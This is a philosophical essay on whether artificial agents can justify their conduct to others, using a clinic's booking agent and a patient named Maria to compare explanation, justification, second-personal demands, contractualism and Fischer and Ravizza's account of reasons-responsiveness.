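# Can artificial agents justify themselves to others? Reasons, social norms and answerability

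## Explanation, justification and the claim about artificial agents

To justify an action to someone is to give them reasons that show it was right, or at least permissible. People expect this of one another every day, and they expect anyone who cannot answer a good objection to back down. Some philosophers hold that a being must be able to take part in this exchange to count as a full agent, or as a moral agent, and many of them think that current artificial systems cannot do it. Lawyers and engineers have taken up the subject because software now helps to decide who gets a loan, a job or a medical treatment. The debate depends on a few notions that people confuse in everyday speech, and an invented case helps to distinguish them.

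### Maria's appointment

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks without step-by-step instruction, to manage its bookings. Maria has an appointment on Tuesday morning. On Monday evening the agent moves it to the following week and gives her slot to another patient. Maria writes to ask why.

The answer might be that the other patient's priority score rose above 80, and that the software reassigns a slot whenever that happens. This gives a cause, and it may be true, but it doesn't tell Maria whether the clinic treated her fairly. She might instead read that the other patient was more urgent. That is a consideration the system could have acted on, supposing for the moment that it acts on considerations at all. A fuller message would add that the clinic puts urgent cases first, a standard that would have worked in Maria's favour had she been the urgent patient.

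But Maria can object that her own condition has worsened since she booked and that nobody has asked her about it. Sending her the policy again would not answer this objection. A reply has to address whether the change in her condition puts her ahead of the other patient. If it does, she should have her slot back; otherwise, the reply has to show why not.

The message about the score is an explanation, an account of why something happened, which need not show that it was right. The message about the clinic's policy offers a justification, which uses reasons or norms to account for why an action was right or permissible. Once Maria objects, the exchange becomes what philosophers call interpersonal justification, in which a speaker addresses a justification to a particular person who may question, reject or accept it. Moral philosophers have theories of what people owe one another in such exchanges.

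The word "reason" is used in both explanation and justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons from motivating reasons. A normative reason is, in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is the consideration in the light of which an agent acted. The same fact can be both. For example, that a sugar tax will reduce child obesity may favour the tax and also be the finance minister's reason for bringing it in. If a corrupt minister brought in the same tax because it helps her husband's low-sugar drinks company, the reduction in obesity would still favour the tax, but it would not be her reason for acting. Likewise, if the booking agent had picked the other patient because she was likelier to leave a kind review, that patient's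 urgency would still have favoured the change but would not have explained why it happened.

The encyclopedia uses Othello to show that what explains an action, what motivates it and what favours it can differ. Othello kills Desdemona for her supposed infidelity. His belief that she was unfaithful explains the killing; the infidelity itself, which never took place, motivates him; and nothing favours what he does. The same can happen in a clinic. Someone mistypes a record, turning a mild rash into chest pain, and Maria loses her slot to the patient with the rash. Most philosophers take normative reasons to be facts, so on their view the patient's supposed urgency was never a reason to move Maria. Some add that only facts an agent could know bear on what it ought to do, and they would judge the decision less harshly.

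Normative reasons can also compete. The other patient's urgency is a reason for the change and Maria's decline is a reason against it, and what the clinic ought to do depends on which is stronger. A good reason for the change therefore justifies it only if that reason outweighs the reasons against it, which is why Maria's objection matters so much.

### Why people may want justifications more than explanations

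Lawmakers who worried about automated decisions called for "explanation". The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, in *Explanation and justification*, argues that this was at least partly a mistake. The European Union's data protection regulation and a Canadian privacy bill that lapsed in 2021 both referred to explaining automated decisions to the people concerned, but neither defined the term. Computer scientists meanwhile had a field called explainable AI, whose methods trace which inputs or internal parts of a system drove its output. Those methods mostly help the people who build or operate the system, while the legal right was meant for the person the system turned down.

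Hadfield gives the example of a refused loan. "We decided it wasn't profitable to lend to you" is a valid justification under the rules of the market. It is not valid to refuse because of the applicant's race, because the applicant did not bribe the loan officer, or because the officer lost the application in a poker game. If the officer were in a brain scanner during the decision, the scan might correctly show that a certain region was instrumental in the refusal, but the applicant would learn nothing useful, since a brain region is neither a good nor a bad reason for denying a loan. Hadfield therefore asks for "justifiable AI", meaning automated decisions that someone can defend under the rules and norms of the society where they are made, before the bodies that already hear such challenges, from professional review boards to courts.

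*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using the two kinds of reason. It criticises programs that explain a complex model's decisions after the fact. One of the best known, LIME, takes a single decision, such as the refusal of a loan to an applicant named Steve, and fits a simple linear model that gives the same result in his case. It then reports the simple model's weights as the explanation, telling Steve how much more income would have got him the loan. But a straight line can touch a curve at one point without following it anywhere else, so another applicant, Stacey, would get different weights even though the lender's model is the same. The explanation does not tell Steve what led to the decision, which is what he expects to hear. It does not give him a normative reason either, because the fitting procedure does not reliably track anything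 moral.

Their alternative is closer to what an appeals court does. The appeals judge asks only whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what really moved the trial judge. They also argue that transparency alone can reduce people's trust. If a simple, fully open formula for sharing out donated organs were fair except that it marked down anyone who drives a red sports car, people who understood it would trust it less.

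Babic and colleagues then imagine Tom, a patient who wants to know why an algorithm has put him at number 57 in a queue of a hundred for a kidney. The first fifty places have gone to white patients in their fifties and in poor health, and the last fifty, including Tom's, to Black patients in their twenties and in good health. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify this, though they allow that a coin toss for every place might be defended as neutral. Their verdict seems less obvious than they suggest, because a rule of treating the sickest first would also put the white patients ahead. In another example, about influenza, they accept that a racial imbalance need not discredit such a rule where one group really is sicker. The case does show that Tom would be disputing which rule is right for kidneys, and no amount of detail about the model's internals would settle that. They therefore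 conclude that what matters to people in his position is "a right to a justification, not a right to an explanation".

They do not think everyone is always owed a justification. Nobody needs one for each prediction of a trading algorithm, but a refusal of scarce medical care plainly calls for one. For many cases in between, they suggest that people could apply for a justification, much as they might lodge an appeal. A justification would check power, because others can attack a stated reason, and would show respect to a person who has lost out. They also see a risk that justifications become stories that keep people quiet.

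The argument has an important exception. Hadfield grants that causes matter wherever a rule governs how a decision may be made, and Babic and colleagues grant that proof of a bribe would interest an appeals court. Such rules are common. A ban on discrimination, for example, concerns what a decision was based on, so a lender cannot show that it obeyed the ban just by giving a respectable reason that could have supported the refusal. If the clinic's software had in fact marked Maria down for an unpaid bill, the policy on urgent cases would not remedy that. The argument therefore shows that an explanation is not enough, and often not what people are after, but it does not show that they can do without one.

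The property at issue is now called algorithmic justifiability. It means, roughly, that people can get an account of why a system's decisions are correct. The account need not come from the system that decided. In one proposal, a second model is trained to justify decisions it had no part in making. Babic and colleagues are sceptical of automating the task because they think people should keep making the choices between moral principles, at least for now. Hadfield describes work on a licensing scheme that would let an organisation use an automated system only if its human managers could justify the system's decisions. On either view, Maria could get her justification without the booking system providing it, because the clinic's manager could telephone her, give her the reason, hear her objection and restore her slot.

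Whether the system could itself justify what it does is a separate question, and it matters to anyone who wants to know what kind of thing the system is.

### Language models and three senses of "agent"

A language model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) describes the standard method for the next stage, in which people rank samples of the model's output, a second model learns to turn these preferences into a single score, and further training pushes the language model towards output that scores well. At this point the model only produces text. It becomes an AI agent when other software gives it a goal and a set of permitted actions, carries out the commands it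 writes, and feeds back the results so that it can choose the next step. At the clinic, the model would take in the waiting list and the booking policy, write a command that moves Maria's appointment and, after she complains, write the reply. Nothing in this arrangement guarantees that the reply reports what produced the command. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) adds that training by ratings works especially well when the behaviour people want to shape is text, but an agent's behaviour also includes actions in the world.

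In computer science, calling such a system an agent means little more than that it pursues goals. This is the thinnest sense of the word, and it applies to a cat chasing a mouse as well as to the booking system. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) recounts that, until language models arrived, most philosophers saw no serious connection between these "agents" and agents as philosophers understand them.

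Philosophers discussing agents have usually had in mind something that acts for reasons. The clinic's system does what the reasons favour when it gives slots to urgent patients, but a wall timer might do the same by luck. The question is whether urgency is ever the system's reason for giving a patient a slot. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports the sceptical view that artificial systems cannot act for reasons, only in accordance with them. *Against Coercion* (2026) distinguishes acting for reasons from pursuing goals by whether the agent thinks and plans explicitly in terms of reasons, a capacity it treats as more specific than the rationality of most animals.

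A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly, and others can hold it responsible for what it does. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) takes three conditions for moral agency from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. The agent must face a choice that matters morally, have the understanding and evidence to make normative judgments about the options, and have the control needed to choose between them. Only some agents meet all three conditions. Small children, for example, act for reasons well before anyone would hold them fully responsible.

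*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* objects to sharp thresholds for agency, arguing that the traditional philosophical conditions exclude most animals as well as machines, and so cannot be a good account of agents in general. Sarma, by contrast, defends a sharp threshold. On this view, agents can be more or less responsive to norms, but anything that lacks the capacity altogether is an instrument, however sophisticated its output.

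### The argument in steps

The claim about artificial agents then runs as follows.

1. An agent in the relevant sense can justify its conduct to those whom it affects.
2. Doing so takes responsiveness to reasons and to social norms, and being bound by what one says.
3. Current artificial systems lack one or more of these.
4. So current artificial systems are not agents in that sense.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and one can accept it while still calling the booking system an agent in the thin sense that it pursues goals. But writers mean different things by the "relevant sense." Sarma means agency as such, while Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, mean moral agency.

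An early version of the first premise appears in robotics. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) adopts the computer scientist Pat Langley's definition of "justified agency", which a system has if it follows society's norms and explains its activities in terms of those norms. Langley's definition sets a target for engineers, whereas the philosophical premise makes this ability a condition of being an agent of the relevant kind.

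The second premise has three requirements. The first, responsiveness to reasons, is the capacity to recognise normative reasons and to act differently when they differ. The clinic's system would show this capacity if Maria's bad news could lead it to give her back her slot. The second is responsiveness to social norms, which are standards that members of a group follow because they expect others to follow them and to demand the same of them. A system responds to a norm only if the norm guides it as a standard, and predicting what people who follow the norm would do is not enough. The third and least familiar requirement is being bound by what one says. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* starts from the observation that assertions and promises always generate commitments and entitlements. If the clinic's receptionist tells Maria that urgent patients come first, the receptionist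 has to defend that claim or take it back, and Maria may rely on it next time.

These requirements correspond to different questions about the messages Maria receives. A well-written message is some evidence that the system can produce good reasons. It does not show whether the system acted on those reasons, whether they bind it the next time a slot comes free, or whether anyone is in a position to hold it to them.

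The sceptics reach the same verdict on the third premise but agree much less about the reasons for it. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the makers of Delphi, a program that passed moral judgment on everyday situations, argued that debate is essential to ethics, that taking part in debate requires agency, and that the models of the time had nothing resembling agency. Sarma argues that the obstacle is design, because training that reduces every value to one score leaves no room for a boundary that the system will not trade away. Sparrow and Flenady report a near consensus that machines cannot be morally responsible, and infer that a machine cannot "stand behind" its words, so a human being has to vouch for them. *Asymmetric Communication* argues that machines lack a standing that people confer on one another and that no internal capacity could secure.

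Other writers reject the premise or expect it to become false. *Against Coercion* holds that current language models arguably already respond to reasons to some degree, and that a weak form of this responsiveness is enough. *Frontier AI Ethics* suggests that agents built on such models could come to offer robust and truthful justifications for their decisions, given how easily they use moral language.

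## Justifying oneself to another person

What the first premise requires of an agent depends on what it takes to justify oneself to somebody. Maria's exchange with the clinic has the main features. A particular person demands an answer, the answer has to rest on something she could accept, and she can dispute it. Four philosophers have built theories of morality or of rights on these features, and they disagree about which matters most.

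### A demand and its addressee

Suppose a man is standing on your foot. *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (Darwall, 2007) compares two ways of giving him a reason to move. The first is to get him to see that you are in pain and hope he sympathizes. A grimace might be enough, and anyone else who could relieve the pain would have the same reason to do so. The second is to demand, as the person whose foot it is, that he get off. The demand concerns what he in particular owes you, and he can accept it only if he accepts your authority to make it. He must then accept that you may complain if he stays.

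Darwall calls reasons that depend on such authority "second-personal", because one person can address them to another as "you". They make the addressee answerable to the speaker, at least for considering the demand if not for complying with it. If Maria writes to the clinic only that she is frightened and getting worse, she gives the manager information that a kind person would act on. If she instead writes that the slot was hers and asks what entitled the clinic to give it away, she is making a claim, and the clinic owes her a reply.

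Darwall also imagines someone who never treads on anyone's feet and treats the rule against it as the strongest of reasons, but who denies that anybody has the authority to demand this of him. He cannot consistently think that other people have a right to his care, and in Darwall's view he cannot even think that he is morally obliged to take care. An engineer could plausibly build a booking system like this, which would never move an urgent patient's appointment but would treat no patient's complaint as a claim on it. Years of good behaviour would not show that the system was answerable to anyone.

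A requirement can exist without anyone having the authority to insist on it. Believing a contradiction violates a requirement of reason, but a stranger has no standing to demand that you be consistent unless the two of you are working something out together. Darwall defines authority, valid demand, responsibility to someone and second-personal reason in terms of one another, and argues that premises involving none of these notions can't establish a conclusion that does. For example, even if it would be very useful for someone to have to answer to you, that alone gives you no authority over them.

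Darwall's theory also covers orders. When a sergeant tells a private to do ten push-ups, she claims a higher rank than his. But an order, unlike brute force, assumes that he can recognise her authority and hold himself to what it requires. If she had no authority and merely threatened him with detention, he would have a reason to obey, but the wrong kind of reason. Korsgaard (2007) points out in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within* that Darwall means these conditions to hold for every genuinely second-personal reason, moral or otherwise. In *The Practical Significance of the Second-Person Relation*, Lewis (2019) thinks more reasons are second-personal than Darwall allows. For example, a request can give you a reason that depends on your relation to the person asking, even if you have no obligation to comply.

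### Terms the other person could accept

Maria's demand gets her a reply, and Scanlon's contractualism offers a test of whether that reply is a good one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles for general conduct that no one could reasonably reject. Bearing a burden under a principle is not enough to make rejecting it reasonable. You also have to consider how the alternatives would affect other people, and you should withdraw your objection if each of them would burden someone else more heavily. People can withdraw an objection for this reason, but they can't stop being in pain because someone else's pain is worse. Maria might well drop her complaint on hearing that the other patient had chest pains.

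People can also object to how a principle treats them. A rule that assigns burdens by race may burden a man no more than a lottery would, but he can still reject it because it treats his race as a reason to burden him.

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) calls this form of justification "interactive", meaning that one person's reasons for rejecting a principle have to stand up against the reasons of people in other positions. He contrasts it with the philosopher Gerald Gaus's view that a principle must be justifiable to each citizen by that citizen's own standards. On Gaus's view, a single person who thought the poor undeserving could block any duty to help them. Scanlon asks how this respects the people who need the help. If he is right, whether Maria is content with the clinic's reply doesn't settle whether it was justified, because she might accept a soothing message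 that fails the test or angrily refuse one that passes it.

### Room to contest the answer

Maria might get an excellent reason and still have no way to dispute it. Forst's *The Justification of Basic Rights* (2017) implies that this would not be enough. Forst argues that every person has a basic moral right to justification, and sets two criteria for the norms that define people's standing in a society. Reciprocity means that no one may make demands that they deny to others, or impose their own particular values and interests on them. Generality means that everyone a norm applies to must have an equal part in justifying it. A review of Forst's earlier book, *The Right to Justification*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls the result a qualified right of veto. Forst is writing about constitutions, and leaves lesser rules to ordinary democratic procedures. But his underlying worry is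 domination, which includes having other people decide your status without you, and a small institution can do something similar to the people who depend on it.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) put still more weight on real discussion. Habermas (1998) argues that a person making a moral judgment can imagine himself into everyone else's situation, as Kant supposed, only where people share much the same interests and conditions of life. Where they don't, each person has to test a norm from their own understanding of themselves and the world, in communication with the others. His discourse principle therefore counts a norm as valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. A manager who sincerely worked out alone what Maria could accept would not have carried out this test, because Maria took no part in it.

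### Where the four disagree

Scanlon doubts that discussion is fundamental. In his view, right and wrong depend on facts about the reasons people have to accept or reject principles, and he somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that they depend on an actual or hypothetical agreement. He thinks that Habermas's appeal to deliberation rests on claims about reasons much like his own. Forst wants both actual procedures and our best judgment of what people could justify to one another. He objects that Habermas's discourse principle, which Habermas regards as rational rather than moral, is too weak a foundation for basic rights. Darwall starts from the equal authority of persons to make claims on one another, and suggests that this could provide a foundation for a theory like Scanlon's. Scanlon takes claims about reasons to be the bedrock, though he adds that "shifting sand"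 may be the better phrase.

These differences affect what a machine would have to do to justify itself. If Scanlon is right, a system could do much of what justification requires by itself, provided that it could judge which principles people might reasonably reject. On Habermas's view, it would have to enter a discussion whose outcome other people could change. Darwall would also require it to recognise the authority of the people making demands on it. A booking system that was excellent at moral reasoning but did not respond to complaints would do fairly well by Scanlon's standard and fail the other two.

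### How strong is the requirement?

The premise can mean at least three things. The ability to justify oneself to others might be necessary for being any kind of agent, only for being a moral agent, or for being a full member of a community whose members hold one another to account. Useful test cases include an infant, a chimpanzee, a corporation and an adult who acts well but can't say why.

As a condition on agency in general, the requirement looks far too strong. A one-year-old pulls her mother's hair and a chimpanzee gets another to help it reach food, and it is hard to describe either without treating them as agents. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they revised in July 2026, go much further down the scale. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees:

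- representing the environment, oneself and the available options;
- having goals;
- assigning expected values to the options;
- choosing among them;
- planning and keeping track of progress;
- learning when results differ from expectations;
- doing all this more or less independently.

A sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef, has a low profile of this kind, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent. They list self-regulation by norms separately, among the capacities of more sophisticated agents. A corporation publishes reasons for its decisions and replies to complaints, so under the strong requirement a bank would count as an agent but a chimpanzee would not.

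Elizabeth Anscombe's work on intention offers a possible defence of the premise. She held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?", in a certain sense, applies to it, and that the agent knows the answer without observing herself. In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney argue that this question implies an "other" who can interpret and challenge the answer, so acting intentionally depends on relations with people who exchange reasons. This may be true of the way adults understand their own actions. But we can also ask why a chimpanzee is reaching for fruit, and answer on its behalf. Anyone who treats the premise as a condition on all agency, as Sarma does, has to explain what infants and apes are doing when they seem to act. One could reserve the word "agency" for the reflective kind, but then the claim that only reflective beings have agency would be true by definition.

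The requirement is much more plausible for moral agency, since few people would blame the one-year-old or the chimpanzee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractualists think that part of being a moral agent is wanting, for its own sake, to be able to justify oneself to others. Followers of Hobbes, who see morality as a bargain for mutual advantage, also expect people to justify themselves, but only as a means to get what they want. The corporation is a harder case because it can answer a demand through employees who can write a reply and directors who can change the policy. If that is enough, the clinic as a whole can already justify itself to Maria, whatever its software could do alone.

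The requirement is close to true by definition for full membership, since a community that holds its members to account needs members who can justify themselves. But a being that cannot do so may still have claims on others. An infant cannot justify herself, yet Forst insists that she has a right to justification. He argues that nobody needs a "justification driver's licence" to hold this right, and that those who cannot yet reason, or no longer can, should be treated according to the best account of their interests and needs. Scanlon suggests that a trustee might hear justifications on behalf of an animal, or else that duties to animals belong to another part of morality. Forst's argument doesn't by itself extend such claims to machines, because he grounds the right in a moral characteristic of human beings.

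### Acting well without being able to say why

The adult who cannot explain herself passes the broadest test, since she is an agent, but she is a problem for the claim that moral agents must be able to justify what they do. Imagine a nurse who stays with a frightened patient long after her shift has ended. When a colleague asks her why, she shrugs and says that it seemed right. The nurse seems to fare worse under this requirement than a glib colleague who went home on time and could defend it at length. Critics would call the requirement over-intellectual, because it treats a talent for talking about morality as morality itself.

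The usual reply is that the requirement concerns a capacity, which people can have without always using it. On Darwall's account, this capacity might be modest. When you hold a man responsible for standing on your foot, you assume that he can see the reason to move, or at least appreciate it once you point it out, but not that he could have put it into words first. Advice is different, because you may have a good reason to take your medicine even if nobody could ever get you to see it, and a doctor can reasonably say "trust me". But blaming someone implies that they should be able to see for themselves that they are to blame. The nurse meets this condition if she would recognise a fair description of what moved her, and if it would trouble her to hear that another patient had needed her more.

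This reply seems right to me about the nurse, but it changes the premise.

The reply defends only the ability to take in reasons, which is less than the ability to produce them. Language models are roughly the opposite of the nurse. They write justifications easily, and the doubt is whether they appreciate a reason when someone points it out, which is a question about reasons-responsiveness. The reply also needs a limit, because a defender could otherwise credit almost anything with a capacity it never shows. If the nurse had ignored every complaint for twenty years, her colleagues would have reason to wonder whether she could take one in.

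### How children come to give reasons

Humans are born unable to justify themselves but learn to within a few years, so their development gives some idea of what the ability is built from. The psychologist Michael Tomasello offers an influential account in *Becoming Human* (2019). *Rethinking Human Development and the Shared Intentionality Hypothesis* (Moll, Nichols and Mackey, 2020) summarises and criticises it. In his account, infants begin to attend to things jointly with another person at about nine months. At about three years, children start to think as members of a group, a "we" that can override what each of them wants, and they protest when someone breaks a shared commitment. At six or seven they enter what Tomasello calls the age of reason, when they argue with reasons, hold others accountable, and can be held accountable themselves.

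Apes follow part of this path. They can keep track of what others have in mind, use others for their own ends and sometimes help them. In Tomasello's view, they lack the structure of human cooperation, in which partners share a goal while each keeps a separate role and point of view. He thinks the human abilities mature on a schedule but also need the right social experience, so practice cannot produce joint attention in a six-month-old, and a child who never had that experience would lose the ability.

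Moll and colleagues accept the broad picture but dispute several of its steps. Tomasello denies that toddlers relate to others as second persons, because they do not yet make claims on people or acknowledge them. Moll and colleagues think this requires too much. Babies of two or three months smile and coo at people, and get upset when an adult looks at them with a still face. A one-year-old who scratches her mother feels no guilt and doesn't apologize, but she does expect her mother to respond to her. This is a version of the objection that an account is too intellectual, applied here to the relation between people rather than to moral agency, as in the nurse's case.

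Moll and colleagues also doubt that three-year-olds think of themselves as members of one group set against others. A girl whose mother shows her how to prepare a potato takes it to be the right way, and need not think of it as "our" way. In one experiment they cite, children raced a competitor to fill a stick with beads. The children could have taken beads from a pile the competitor also needed, but those younger than four or five did not see the point of doing so and attended only to their own stick. Moll and colleagues conclude that such young children treat things as simply good or bad, without seeing that this can depend on whose side one is on. They think Tomasello gives too little weight to the change at four or five, when children come to understand that people can see the same thing differently and that some of them can be mistaken.

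That change seems important for justification. To answer Maria's objection, the clinic has to understand that the situation looks different to her, and a child who cannot yet contrast two points of view could hardly do this. The two sides disagree about whether a child becomes a "you" by learning to give and demand reasons, or is already a "you" and learns to give reasons within that relationship. Neither side claims that infants can give or demand reasons. The babies' behaviour supports the second view, at least if "second person" means someone who seeks a response but does not yet make demands.

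Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, applies the evolutionary side of this work to machines. He suggests that animals on the line leading to humans had distinct architectures for agency, each more complex than the last, and that humans then formed shared agencies, which they coordinate through language. Designers who want more human-like systems could learn from that sequence. Language models developed in nearly the reverse order, with language first and goals and actions afterwards. Fluent reason-giving is therefore weaker evidence of the underlying ability in a machine than in a seven-year-old, whose fluency comes after years of acting and sharing goals with other people. Language models may still have what children have, because there may be more than one route to the same ability.

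### Artificial agents as members of a community

Chai and Railton also look to childhood, but for advice on how to bring up artificial agents. Parents cannot make a child safe by teaching her to obey every adult, since some adults are mistaken or malicious. At the age of three or four, children in a range of cultures begin to resist requests they see as harmful or unfair. Chai and Railton think capable AI agents will likewise need some judgment of their own, guided by basic ethical principles and standards for forming beliefs. They expect developing this judgment to take practice as well as rules, and warn that AI agents have no evolved inclination to get on with others.

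They propose that society could hold such agents accountable much as it does corporations. A company can own property, break the law and pay a fine without having a unified mind or moral feelings. They argue that it is enough that a company can pursue goals, cooperate, follow or violate norms, and gain or lose from its actions. Penalties such as restricted access to resources could teach an AI agent to behave better. They admit that it may be hard to tell which agent did what, because the program driving a car may run partly in the cloud, and developers keep updating and replacing their systems.

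This would give institutions a way to control artificial agents, but it falls short of answerability as Darwall understands it. A system that changes its behaviour only to avoid losing resources is like the private who does his push-ups only because he fears detention. Chai and Railton's account of why AI agents would accept shared norms has a similar limit. They reason that such agents, like people, would want freedom, security and resources for their goals, and would therefore gain from rules against domination and deceit. This is closer to Hobbes's bargain than to Scanlon's contractualism. It gives an agent a reason to justify itself to those whose cooperation it needs, but much less reason to justify itself to Maria, who can do nothing for it. Companies are also tempted to ignore people who can do nothing for them, but the people who run companies can be ashamed of what they have done.

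Zhang and Varshney doubt that an AI system could be a partner in such exchanges. They describe an artist who uses an AI tool to draw part of a picture and, when someone asks about the shading, can only say that the tool did it that way. Sailors in a storm may not know the whole plan either, but they can defer to a captain who knows it and could explain it. Zhang and Varshney argue that nobody can defer to an AI tool in this way, because it lacks consciousness and so cannot take part in the mutual recognition that reason-giving needs. In their view, even a perfect model of human minds would only simulate this recognition.

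Much depends on how demanding that recognition is. Lewis describes a caller who has been answering a customer service line's recorded questions and suddenly realises that the last one came from a living person. The relation has changed, but philosophers disagree about what a second-person relation requires. Proposed requirements include that both parties are actual people, that they act together, or that they are emotionally engaged with each other. For Donald Davidson, the other party must be able to interpret what the speaker says, and the speaker must recognise this. Robert Brandom adds that the other party must assess the speaker's claims from a position of its own. Lewis presents both conditions without mentioning consciousness. A model that replies aptly to Maria's objection behaves like an interpreter, though it is less clear that it has a position of its own to defend. Zhang and Varshney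 may be right that consciousness is necessary, but they need an argument against these less demanding views.

Their case is also stronger for some parts of the exchange than for others. Suppose the booking system tells the clinic's manager that the rule about urgent patients doesn't cover people who get worse after they book. The manager ought to take the objection seriously whether or not the system is conscious, because it is a good objection and patients like Maria could make it themselves. If she ignores it, she wrongs those patients, but it is much harder to see how she would wrong the software, or what would give it the authority to insist on an answer.

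## Responsiveness to reasons

The nurse who couldn't say why she stayed late may still have been responding to a reason. If her patient had fallen asleep, or a relative had come to sit at the bedside, she would have gone home. Philosophers define reasons-responsiveness by what an agent would have done if the reasons had been different. The most influential definition comes from Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their book *Responsibility and Control*. They wanted to know what kind of control over an action makes a person responsible for it.

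Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, distinguishes regulative control from guidance control. An agent has regulative control if it could really have chosen and done something else, and guidance control if it steers its own behaviour in a certain way, whether or not it had any alternative. He argues that responsibility requires only guidance control, which people could have even if the past and the laws of nature settled everything they do. On this account, the fact that the booking system's program and inputs determined its decision does not rule out its being responsible. Its responsibility depends on how the process behind the decision deals with reasons.

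### Recognising a reason and acting on it

Fischer and Ravizza call that process the "mechanism". It might be ordinary deliberation or an irresistible urge. To test it, we imagine the same kind of mechanism at work in other circumstances where there is sufficient reason to do something else. The agent might fail to recognise this reason, which is a failure of receptivity. Or it might recognise the reason but not choose or act accordingly, which is a failure of reactivity.

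*Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* sets out the versions of the account that Fischer and Ravizza reject. A mechanism is strongly reasons-responsive if, whenever it operated and there was sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise that reason, choose accordingly and carry out the choice. This is too demanding a requirement for moral responsibility. A shoplifter may know that stealing is wrong and be able to resist his desire to steal, but steal anyway. He is surely to blame even though he isn't strongly responsive.

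Weak reasons-responsiveness requires only one possible scenario in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, recognises it, and does otherwise. This requirement is too weak, because a shoplifter could meet it even if nothing could stop him except seeing a teenager read a certain novel in the café next door, which he would take as a reason not to steal. We would not say that such a person has self-control.

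Fischer and Ravizza therefore settle on a moderate version that sets a higher standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, give its two conditions:

- The mechanism is regularly receptive. There are possible scenarios in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and together they form an understandable pattern. Some of the reasons it can recognise must be moral ones.
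- The mechanism is at least weakly reactive. In at least one possible scenario, the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason.

Fischer and Ravizza's example of a pattern that makes no sense is a concertgoer who has paid $50 for a ticket. She would see a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy, but not a price of $6 million. Unless she can explain this, it is hard to believe that she understands how a price can be a reason not to buy. Fischer and Ravizza suggest an imaginary interview in which a third party asks the agent about actual and hypothetical cases. The answers should make sense in light of the agent's own values and beliefs, and should be at least partly grounded in reality.

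They require less of an agent's ability to act on reasons because they think reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. The weak-willed shoplifter would have run from a policeman, so he could also have acted on his knowledge that stealing is wrong. Many commentators have rejected this claim. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) discusses an objection from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who constructed a case to show that weak reactivity is not enough, and Todd and Tognazzini report that Fischer himself came to think the rest of the theory could survive without the claim. The claim looks especially doubtful for software. The booking system might be able to restore a slot after a cancellation but lack permission to do so once another patient has confirmed. Its acting on one reason would then be little evidence that it could have acted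 on Maria's.

### Six changes to Maria's case

Suppose the system moved Maria's appointment because the other patient was more urgent, and that this was the right decision. Before each decision, it writes a note stating who should have the slot. For now we can treat the note as an accurate record of what the system recognises, although experiments on stated reasons give reason to doubt such records. The table shows how three imaginary systems, all of which moved Maria's appointment in the original case, respond to six changes to the facts.

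| What changes | What the reasons favour | Thorough system | Weak-willed system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other patient is less urgent than Maria | Maria keeps her slot | Notes this, keeps her slot | Notes this, moves her | Misses this, moves her |
| Maria gets worse and is now the more urgent | Maria keeps her slot | Notes this, keeps her slot | Notes this, moves her | Notes this, keeps her slot |
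| Maria gets very much worse | Maria keeps her slot | Notes this, keeps her slot | Notes this, moves her | Misses this, moves her |
| The other patient cancels | Maria keeps her slot | Notes this, keeps her slot | Notes this, keeps her slot | Misses this, moves her |
| Maria is due an injection that cannot wait a week | Maria keeps her slot | Notes this, keeps her slot | Notes this, moves her | Misses this, moves her |
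| The other patient has a different surname | Maria moves, as before | Moves her | Moves her | Moves her |
| **Versions met** | | Strong, moderate and weak | Moderate and weak | Weak only |

Strong responsiveness covers every possible scenario, so six cases can't establish it. The last row therefore assumes that the systems would keep behaving as they did in those cases. The weak-willed system is like the man who steals although he knows better. It recognises reasons in a sensible pattern and has acted on one of them, which is enough for moderate responsiveness. The erratic system is like the concertgoer, because it gives way when Maria gets worse but not when she gets much worse.

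A system that noted every reason correctly but still moved Maria every time would meet none of the versions. So when a language model only answers questions about who should have the slot, its answers can show receptivity, but they don't test whether it would act on the reasons it recognises.

The surname case exposes a gap in the definitions, which cover only what should happen when there is sufficient reason to do otherwise. A change of surname provides no such reason, so a system that responded to every good reason could meet the strong version even if it also let Maria keep her slot whenever her rival's surname began with K. The interview might reveal the problem, since an answer that appealed to surnames would have little grounding in reality. Anyone testing a machine should also include changes that ought not to affect its decision.

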